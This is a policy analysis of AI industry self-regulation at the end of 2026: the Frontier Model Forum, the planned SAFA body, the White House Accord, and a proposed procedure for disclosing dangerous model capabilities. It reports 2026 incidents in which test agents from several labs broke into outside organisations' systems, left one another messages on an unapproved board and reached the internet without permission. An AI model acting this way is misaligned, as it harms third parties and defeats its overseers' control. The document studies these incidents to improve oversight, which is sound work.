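A law of this kind could take years, so Thomas proposes a temporary route. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make some voluntary agreements without antitrust liability, and the government could then buy AI only from developers that met the resulting standards. This would let companies cooperate and put some commercial pressure on them, but it would give the government no power over a company that stayed out. It would also depend on the Defense Production Act, a security law whose renewal, like that of the cyber-sharing act, has been in doubt, according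 to CNAS.

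## The AI industry's bodies and pledges at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, no American law gave an industry body authority over AI developers, so the companies' safety arrangements were voluntary. The companies shared information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and six of them had signed a White House accord on auditing their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in both and were also planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

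### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more, including Nvidia and Cohere, followed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, invest in security, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

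In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues later scored these 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit only for what they could find in public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

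The scores measure what an outsider could confirm, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. It has its own reasons to protect them, because they are valuable, and it may not want to describe its defenses to thieves. But a company that breaks a promise nobody can check is unlikely to be caught, so p in the compliance condition is close to zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Others signed later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly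 any companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

These criteria were much stricter than the Seoul promise. A company that published even a poor framework had fulfilled the easiest part of that promise. Chemical companies could meet their commitments under Responsible Care just as easily.

### The Frontier Model Forum

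Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By April 2026, every major frontier lab except xAI was a member, according to Lawfare.

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit" that works to identify good safety practice, advance research and help companies, governments and researchers share information. At its launch the founders planned for an executive board to lead it and an advisory board to help set its priorities. Later in 2023 they and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research.

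Sharing information took longer to arrange. The FMF spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. In the meantime, it tried informal briefings. For example, when Anthropic published several ways of getting past models' safeguards, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025, all the members signed an information-sharing agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and open only to members. The agreement covers three kinds of information.

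| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model or its safeguards | A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards; tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it | Who the attackers may be, how they get in, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, acting autonomously |

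A company gives away little when it reports a jailbreak, because its rivals may well have the same weakness and would also rather fix it quietly. Reporting a capability of concern is harder because it reveals to competitors what a model can do, perhaps before its release, and may alarm regulators. The legal protection is also weaker, since the 2015 cyber-sharing act does not cover evidence that a model can help make a weapon. Members are therefore likely to report many jailbreaks but few capabilities of concern.

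The FMF's public account doesn't settle whether they did. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had "successfully shared the covered information" and used it to make their models safer. It mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but gives no example of one company reporting a dangerous capability to another. Members had also worked together on dual-use prompts, which either a legitimate scientist or a would-be attacker might write. They produced guidance on how models should answer questions about biology and cybersecurity, and data for testing the answers.

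This is useful work if it happened as described, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the update contains no figures, so an outsider can't tell how many reports members sent, how quickly they arrived, whether anyone changed a model because of them, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them, as a single participant did in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing program. People know about that program's weakness because an inspector general published the numbers.

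The FMF could publish numbers too without revealing secrets. GIFCT, the platforms' forum against terrorist material, reports how many hashes its database holds and how often it activates its emergency procedure. A yearly count of FMF reports in each category, with the number of companies that sent at least one, would show whether the agreement was active. Because the FMF has only a handful of members, it might have to leave out the companies' names, but it could still publish the totals.

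The FMF also plans to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to open more channels to governments. A jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on an outsider's, so the public would benefit if warnings reached outsiders too. To keep membership worth paying for, the FMF could send outsiders only urgent warnings and reserve its detailed tools for companies that contribute.

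The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists a brief on incident reporting and response that the FMF published in May 2026, so the FMF has at least begun to consider what should happen after a warning. Under its agreement, each company still decides what to report, and a member that withholds information breaks no rule.

### From a federal plan to a private one

By the summer of 2026, the largest developers were asking for something stronger. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal rules in June, and that Google's used FINRA's structure. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

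Hassabis wanted independent technical experts to review models under federal supervision. The industry would pay, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick also favored the general idea.

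The White House drafted an executive order to create a body with federal oversight, but the draft stalled. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both may be right, since officials could have withdrawn their support after the two executives objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

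The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talking before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, and details of SAFA emerged on September 24.

As planned, SAFA would

- support outside testing of models before release,
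- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents,
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices,
- set qualifications for independent auditors and certify them.

The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive by early December.

The plan to make old promises more specific addresses a real problem, because a promise to test models "externally" could mean anything from a week with a friendly consultant to months of work by specialists with full access. If SAFA defined the minimum, an auditor would have a standard to check against, and a company could no longer claim credit for testing that fell short of it.

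How much SAFA could achieve depends on three decisions that its planners had either not made or not made public when these reports appeared.

**Penalties.** Nobody had explained what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. Unlike FINRA, it would have no federal law behind it. It could write penalties into a contract and let an outside group enforce them, as the clothing brands did in Bangladesh. Without a similar arrangement, a company that disliked a penalty could leave SAFA.

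**Membership.** SAFA would set the standards for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round, though SAFA could include them once their models became capable enough. A narrow start would make agreement easier, but it would give the founders' rivals an advantage if the tests delayed a release, and so give the founders a reason to keep the tests short.

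The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. If SAFA runs tests, its staff can compare companies directly, as INPO's inspectors do with reactors. If it only certifies auditors, developers can shop for a lenient one, and SAFA will have to watch the auditors closely.

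The choice of leaders will matter too. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. 李 adds that the working group had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

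Experts without ties may be hard to find. Few people understand these models well enough to judge a developer's tests, and many of them have worked for or with a developer. Christiano, for example, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, so he would have links to both a founding company and the government's testers. SAFA could manage this by publishing such ties and keeping anyone with a link to a company out of decisions about that company's models.

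### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day.) The signers, whom Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists, were

- Sundar Pichai of Google,
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic,
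- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta,
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI,
- Elon Musk of xAI (later reports name his company SpaceX instead),
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

So the two executives who had reportedly opposed a federal body were willing to sign a voluntary accord. Microsoft, a founder of the FMF, did not sign it.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are not doing what their developers intend. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
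2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Most of this concerns a company's management system, as did the chemical industry's certificates. But the accord also contains a standard for results. A model that hacks into another company plainly fails that standard, even if its developer's paperwork is good.

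The fourth layer may be the most valuable. At Peach Bottom, INPO warned managers for more than two years before it put its whole case to the directors. Under the accord, the auditor would report to directors from the start. This could matter in AI as well, because executives would find it harder to dismiss a warning that directors had also received. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

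The reports go only to the company, however, and the accord does not require an auditor to tell the public, the government or other developers about a failure. It also does not require chief executives to see their companies' grades next to their rivals', though the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards and could compare results at those meetings.

The accord also has no penalties for violations and no body to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no new legal duty, though it mentions that the government might eventually turn the measures into law. Five of the six signatories had already promised outside testing in 2023, so the important question was whether they would do more to carry it out this time.

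In December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published the timetable below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
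| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates improve on the 2023 promises because anyone can ask a company in January for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies have not agreed on exactly which "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore meet every deadline by hiring a firm for a narrow audit. The companies will also choose auditors before SAFA exists to certify any, so each will set its own standard for who is qualified.

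LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate.

The administration has some power over these companies outside the accord. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government also reviews leading models before release under a nominally voluntary framework, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a licensing system in effect. A developer that embarrassed the White House by ignoring the accord might have trouble releasing its next model.

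This threat is a kind of S in the compliance condition, because a company can't escape it by withdrawing its signature. But it is a poor substitute for a stated penalty, because companies can't predict which failures would provoke officials, and officials could use the same power against a company they disliked for other reasons. The review's rules are also private, and smaller labs have complained about that, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

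According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants from several of the same companies also contributed to the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. The principles are a statement of values for AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, and they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

### Measuring the three against older bodies

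The table compares the three arrangements on the features that mattered most in other industries.

| | FMF | SAFA, as reported | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None announced | Certified outside auditors; perhaps its own tests | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None announced | Undecided | None |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of other members' reports | Unknown | Bad publicity and possible trouble with the White House |
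| Reporting channel | Voluntary reports between members | Rules for incident reports, with recipients not yet public | Staff and auditors report to the company's own board |
| Independence | The industry supports it | Three developers are designing it; some possible leaders come from outside | The auditor and board committee are meant to be independent, but the company picks the auditor |
| Government backing | None | None; the companies plan to launch it without oversight | The president signed it and a task force set dates, but it has no legal force |

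None of the three could reliably make a developer hold back a profitable model during a race. The FMF's reports are surely worth something to a leading developer, but probably much less than a month's lead over its rivals. The accord might raise the chance of catching a breach, but the only people certain to hear about the breach work for the company or sit on its board.

The accord, SAFA and the FMF could do more together, but nothing yet connects them. The accord gives each company an auditor, SAFA could decide what the auditor must examine, and the FMF already has a channel for passing findings to other developers. For now, an auditor who found under the accord that a model could help make a biological weapon would tell the company's directors, who could then choose whether to report it through the FMF.

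### A cartel, a fig leaf or a start

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has his own interest here, since Cohere competes with these labs, but SAFA's founders would write the tests that determine which rival models need evaluation. DNA suppliers and social media platforms have faced the same complaint when less was at stake.

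Other critics expect SAFA to do too little. Stan reports that Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI. According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new organization, whether or not it solves the problem. Events since 2023 give this criticism some support, because the companies have promised outside testing more than once and are still arranging it.

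Gomez's objection and this one call for different remedies. SAFA needs independent directors and a right of appeal if it is likely to be too strict with outsiders, and published results and a penalty the founders can't avoid if it is likely to be too lenient with them. It could easily have both faults, as NASD did when it had broad powers over thousands of brokers but failed to use them against the dealers who dominated Nasdaq.

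Defenders of industry bodies point out that the alternatives also have weaknesses, such as government limits on engineers' pay. On capture, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* reasonably points out that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least give officials and outsiders a recognized role. The Washington Examiner adds that frontier AI changes faster than federal agencies usually write rules.

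These are good arguments, but people mostly made them for a body under government supervision. SAFA would keep the advantages in pay and speed but lose much of the protection against capture. The SEC can review FINRA's rules and step in when FINRA fails to act, but no official would do this for SAFA.

The best defense of the current arrangements is that weak bodies have often grown stronger. Amodei called the accord "a start", although the White House adviser David Sacks treated it more as a finished achievement. Amodei's view has good precedents. The chemical distributors, for example, began with self-assessments, then added outside reviews of documents, and within about seven years had compulsory audits and expulsions.

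The North American power grid is a more dramatic example. Utilities founded a reliability council in 1968, after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario, and for decades companies could ignore its standards without being fined. In 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people. Two years later Congress passed a law to make reliability standards compulsory, and the council's successor now enforces them. It helped that the industry already had an organization with technical staff and a set of standards, so Congress did not have to create them during a crisis.

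But outside pressure drove both changes. The distributors needed to satisfy the manufacturers that supplied them, and the grid's council got real power only after a second disaster and a new law. Where that pressure was missing or went away, bodies often stayed weak. Responsible Care added independent audits after more than a decade and still had no measurable effect on emissions. The online advertisers' privacy group shrank when regulators stopped asking for a law. These examples don't show how often weak bodies improve, especially since people tend to forget the ones that quietly closed, but they suggest what makes improvement likely.

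AI companies are under growing pressure of this kind. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Lets CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities |
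| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Requires approval before a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills could plausibly give legal force to the industry's own work. If SAFA had already written good standards for auditors, a regulator could adopt them when deciding which organizations to trust. Auditors who had spent a year examining models under the accord would also be better prepared for the job. But if SAFA's standards were lax, the same process would give them official approval, so a regulator would need the power to reject them.

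The companies could also use SAFA and the accord to argue that Congress doesn't need to act. Legislators could ask for the audits' scope and main findings before accepting that argument.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, that would be the second half of 2028. Until then, developers would operate largely under their current arrangements, state and European law, and any White House pressure.

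## Sharing a finding that a model has a dangerous capability

Suppose a company's testers find, a month before a planned release, that its new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Other developers would want to know, because their next models may be able to do the same. The FMF's agreement allows the company to tell them but doesn't require it to.

Programmers handle security flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to write a fix, then publishes the details so that users install the fix and other programmers avoid the mistake. This routine is an obvious template for AI, but a dangerous-capability finding (evidence that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm) is harder to handle.

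A software maker can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, without taking away anything users want. A model's dangerous ability, however, usually comes from the same knowledge that makes the model useful to honest biologists or programmers. The developer can limit who may use the model, filter its answers or train it to refuse some requests, but the model still has the ability, and people may find ways to use it.

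AI developers use similar methods, so a capability found in one model will probably appear in others, whereas a flaw in one company's software often reveals little about a competitor's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities the company's own had shown. A warning about a capability therefore partly concerns models that have not finished training.

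News that a model has a dangerous capability is useful to competitors, who learn that a line of research has worked, and to attackers, who learn that the model is worth stealing or tricking. Details of a software flaw lose most of their danger once users have installed the fix, but no equivalent fix makes news of a model's capability less dangerous.

A company that reports a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model may have to delay the product, whereas it loses nothing by reporting a flaw in someone else's software. The company can also more easily persuade itself that there is nothing to report, because a capability is a matter of degree. A finder can usually prove a software flaw by demonstrating it, but whether a model gives an amateur "serious" help depends on how hard the testers try and how well the amateur would have done with a search engine.

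### Deadlines for flaws and for capabilities

Researchers who find software flaws set deadlines for publishing them because makers sometimes ignored their reports for months. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since the late 1980s, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can update. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days.

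These deadlines work because the finder can publish and the maker wants to have a fix ready first. Neither condition holds for most capability findings. The people who find a dangerous ability usually work for the developer or under contract to it, so no outsider can set a deadline. If someone did publish the details on day 90, there might still be no fix, and the public would be worse off. Deadlines for AI make more sense for private warnings, with a later deadline for a public summary that leaves out the dangerous details.

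*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts the software industry's disclosure routine to AI. Under the definition it borrows, a capability is "dual-use" if it could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or help a model evade human control. Whoever found such a capability would send evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular danger, and give them as much time as possible before the news became public.

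Their best idea is that the fix can be outside the model. If a new model is unusually good at finding security holes, for example, the government and the developer can use it to find and close holes in power grids and water systems before other people have anything similar. If a model makes it easier to design a pathogen, governments can start on countermeasures. A dangerous capability can't be patched in the usual sense, but a warning still gives people time to protect whatever the model could be used to attack.

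Companies may be reluctant to report to a coordinator in government, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues list among those to solve. They hoped to strengthen a then-existing federal reporting duty, but that duty rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. An industry body with an independent custodian might get more reports, but the serious ones would still need to reach the government.

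### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases are a fair way to judge how well developers warn one another, because all four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing pilot, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). But the cases are not typical, because each had a victim outside the company, which makes an incident harder to keep quiet than a worrying test score.

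The dates for OpenAI come from its technical report, and most of the dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates for Meta and Google come mainly from press reports. Irregular is a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices that AI agents are leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
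| June 27 | An alarm leads OpenAI's staff to similar activity in a cybersecurity test; they let the test continue |
| July 6 | OpenAI tells the software company JFrog about a flaw in its product that the agents had used |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack with its own tests and tells Hugging Face |
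| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three intrusions, the earliest from April |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organizations |
| Late July | Irregular notifies "all relevant labs", including Google |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public and urges other developers to search their records |
| August 4 | Britain's AI Security Institute reports that an Anthropic model took unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests |
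| August 5 | The Information reports an intrusion by a Meta model, and Meta confirms it |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth intrusion, from January |
| September 18 | The Wall Street Journal reports three intrusions by a Google model in May, and Google confirms them |

Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, and that neither it nor Irregular had known about the fault in the test setup until then. So when Irregular warned the other labs in late July, it was almost certainly passing on what Anthropic had just found. OpenAI's announcement thus seems to have led, within about ten days, to Google learning about intrusions its own model had carried out in May.

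Meta probably learned the same way. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Irregular had run the test, but Meta's account of when it found out is not public. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on August 7 to ask for that date, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency. She asked for answers by September 7, but Meta does not appear to have published any.

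The warnings we can trace went through a public announcement and a contractor that several labs happened to share. We don't know whether any also went through the FMF. OpenAI may have warned its rivals privately before July 21, but Anthropic cites only the public disclosure as its reason for searching. On July 24, AI executives were publicly calling on OpenAI to explain more about the attack (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*), so any private briefings had not reached or satisfied everyone.

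OpenAI handled the software flaw much better than the finding about its models. It told JFrog about the flaw a day after confirming that agents had compromised the product. But the people in charge of the response did not yet understand the agents' messages to one another, although another OpenAI team had seen them in May. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's security staff had a routine for handling software flaws but apparently none for handling evidence that models were cooperating without permission.

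The victims often depended on the developer to tell them about the intrusion. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems, but for several days it and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected their findings on July 20 by comparing the stolen credentials that each had found.

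Google and Meta confirmed their cases only after journalists had reported them, though Meta might have been about to announce its own. Google had known about its case for about seven weeks. It felt that the intrusions did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google's position has some merit. It had made sure the three victims knew, its model had stopped after identifying the targets as real, and Irregular says it had fixed the fault weeks earlier, as The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported. But other developers would have learned something from how a Google model behaved when it unexpectedly reached the real internet, and at least one of them, Anthropic, was studying that question at the time.

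### What the investigators could see

OpenAI brought in METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board between July 7 and 13, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

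OpenAI chose those dates, which cover the attack but leave out the June 27 alarm and what the team saw in May. Those two episodes matter most for understanding why a warning wasn't passed on. To its credit, OpenAI described both in its own report, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its account.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers records from outside the period of the intrusions. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The preparation alone was useful, because while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found the fourth intrusion, which its first search of 141,006 test runs had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

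Anthropic also changed its explanation of the intrusions. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which had been told that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the systems were real. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose. I think such a mistake is acceptable for the sake of telling people within a week, as long as the correction follows.

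### From a test result to a warning

An AI body could turn these lessons into a fixed procedure, and most of the steps have a precedent in another industry.

The procedure needs a trigger that members agree on before anyone runs a test. It might be a score above a set limit, or any unauthorized action outside the test environment. Staff should also have to start the procedure if they can't quickly rule either out. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the attack, under which responders to a severe alarm should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The trigger will fail if members set the limit just above what their current models can do, or define the trigger loosely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a vague definition can lead to too few reports, or to too many from companies afraid of liability.

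The report then goes to a custodian, as a pilot's report goes to NASA. The custodian should accept reports from outside testers and employees as well as from companies, since managers may prefer to delay reporting. The custodian can match reports that mean little separately, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did on their own. Because readers will often guess which of the few developers a report came from, the custodian should promise to limit who sees it rather than promise anonymity.

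A second party repeats the test. This could be a government institute or an independent group such as METR, and INPO's use of inspectors from outside the utility is a precedent. A developer can undermine the check by restricting the second party's time and access. Repeating the test can also be dangerous. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all got into real systems from an outside company's test environments, which had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the precautions the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should seal the test environment and verify the seal, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time. An AI body could require the same of anyone who confirms findings.

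Next, the custodian and the second tester assign a severity tier. Three tiers would probably be enough:

- *Watch*, for a result close to the limit.
- *Serious*, for a result above the limit when the developer still controls the model and its safeguards mostly work.
- *Critical*, when the safeguards fail, someone has stolen or released the weights, or harm is under way.

INPO's grades show that experts can agree on a scale and make executives care about it. But putting a finding in a high tier may delay the model's release, so the developer will argue for a low one. Reviewers can also ask the wrong question. FAA reviewers, for example, judged close calls around Reagan National mainly by whether anyone had broken a rule.

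### Who learns what, and how soon

The tier determines how fast the news spreads, and each recipient gets only the information it can use. The table shows a plausible schedule for a serious finding. For a critical one, every step except the public summary should happen within about a day.

| Recipient | What it receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The company's name, the result and whether anyone outside already has the model | 1 day |
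| Government testing institute | The same notice, then the full evidence | 1 day, then 1 week |
| Any outside victim | What happened to its systems | 1 day |
| Safety staff at other developers | The kind of ability, a way to test for it and safeguards that help | 1 week |
| Companies that can block the harm, such as DNA suppliers | What to watch for | 1 week |
| The public | The type of finding, its tier and what members did about it | 1 month |

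The cybersecurity centers' Traffic Light Protocol is the precedent for sorting recipients this way, and in both systems a label can't stop anyone from passing the information on. The FMF's agreement also restricts members to using what they learn for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards and tests. One of the nine is "safety-specific" model development, which will be hard to distinguish from ordinary development, especially if the same engineers do both.

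The reporting deadline should run from the first alarm that staff can't explain. OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting its tests with Hugging Face, but that was more than three weeks after the alarm of June 27 and about eight weeks after late May. If a one-day deadline had applied on June 27, a custodian would have received notice almost two weeks before the attack. The custodian might have taken it as lightly as OpenAI's own staff did, but somebody with no stake in the test would have seen it.

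The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to state a cause before they have worked it out. The first notice should therefore state only what the company has observed, and later notices can correct it.

Notifying the government follows the arrangement in which INPO alerts the NRC to serious problems at a plant. The Frontier Model Forum sees a risk here too that companies will share less if sharing information triggers a legal duty to report. Sending the notice to an institute that tests models, rather than to an agency that fines companies, would reduce that fear but not remove it, because government bodies can share information with each other. The institute also needs enough staff to act on what it receives.

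For the joint response, each developer runs the shared test on its own newest model and replies to the custodian in writing. CAST, which plans safety measures for airlines, works somewhat like this, with inspectors checking that an airline has considered a known risk. Each developer should decide separately whether to delay a release, for antitrust reasons. The custodian can't stop a developer from releasing anyway, but it can tell the company's directors and the government that the developer didn't answer the warning.

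The public summary has precedents in NASA's newsletter and OpenAI's August report. Companies will tend to publish it late and keep it vague. Setting a fixed date helps with the delay. To keep the summary specific, the custodian should write it, and the company should be able to add a reply but not veto the summary.

Finally, an auditor checks a sample of each member's test records for findings the member should have reported. The chemical distributors expelled members that would not let auditors in, and an AI body could do the same. The search may be hard, since Anthropic badly wanted to find every case and still missed one the first time. An auditor would also have little to sample without a log of such incidents. METR wants companies to keep one systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder.

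### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, six developers have adopted this procedure, and one of them, Company A, plans to release a model in four weeks. The test they agreed on measures how much a model helps people with no training in biology to plan dangerous laboratory work. Half the volunteers use the model with its safeguards off, the other half use only a search engine, and experts mark the plans. The limit is a gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups' pass rates.

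With 100 people in each group, 30 percent pass with the model and 6 percent without it, a gap of 24 percentage points. Chance could easily move that gap by 10 points in either direction, so the true gap might be just under the limit. Company A would like to rerun the test before it tells anyone, but the procedure requires it to report first.

Within one day, Company A tells the custodian and the government's testing institute that an unreleased model has exceeded the limit in biology, that nobody outside the company has the model, and that the result is unconfirmed. The half-page notice contains none of the volunteers' plans.

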